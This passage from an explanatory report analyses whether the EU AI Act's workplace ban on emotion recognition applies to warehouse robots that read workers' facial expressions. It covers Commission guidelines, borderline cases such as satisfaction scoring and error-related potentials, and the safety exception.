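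The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and Agent Scout (2026) still described it as in force in April 2026. Lifting it would require a change to the Act, so it presumably still applied in late 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, it binds both the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, which for a warehouse robot means the manufacturer and the employer.

A robot that reads workers' faces could fall under the ban if it infers their emotions. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not legally binding. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that, under these guidelines, detecting a smile only counts as emotion recognition if the system concludes that the person is happy. A warehouse robot that labelled a worker as frustrated would therefore almost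 certainly break the law, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

It is harder to say whether a robot built like the taxi system infers emotion. Its manufacturer could argue that it converts eyebrow movements to a score without inferring any emotion. But the Act's introductory text lists satisfaction as an emotion, and estimating how satisfied a worker is with the robot is very close to inferring satisfaction. It is even less clear whether detecting error-related potentials counts, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion.

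The safety exception would probably cover a robot that stops its arm when a nearby worker looks alarmed, but not one that watches faces to learn how to stack boxes. A company that wanted to learn from remote supervisors' frowns would face the same restrictions, because those supervisors are also at work when they watch a robot.
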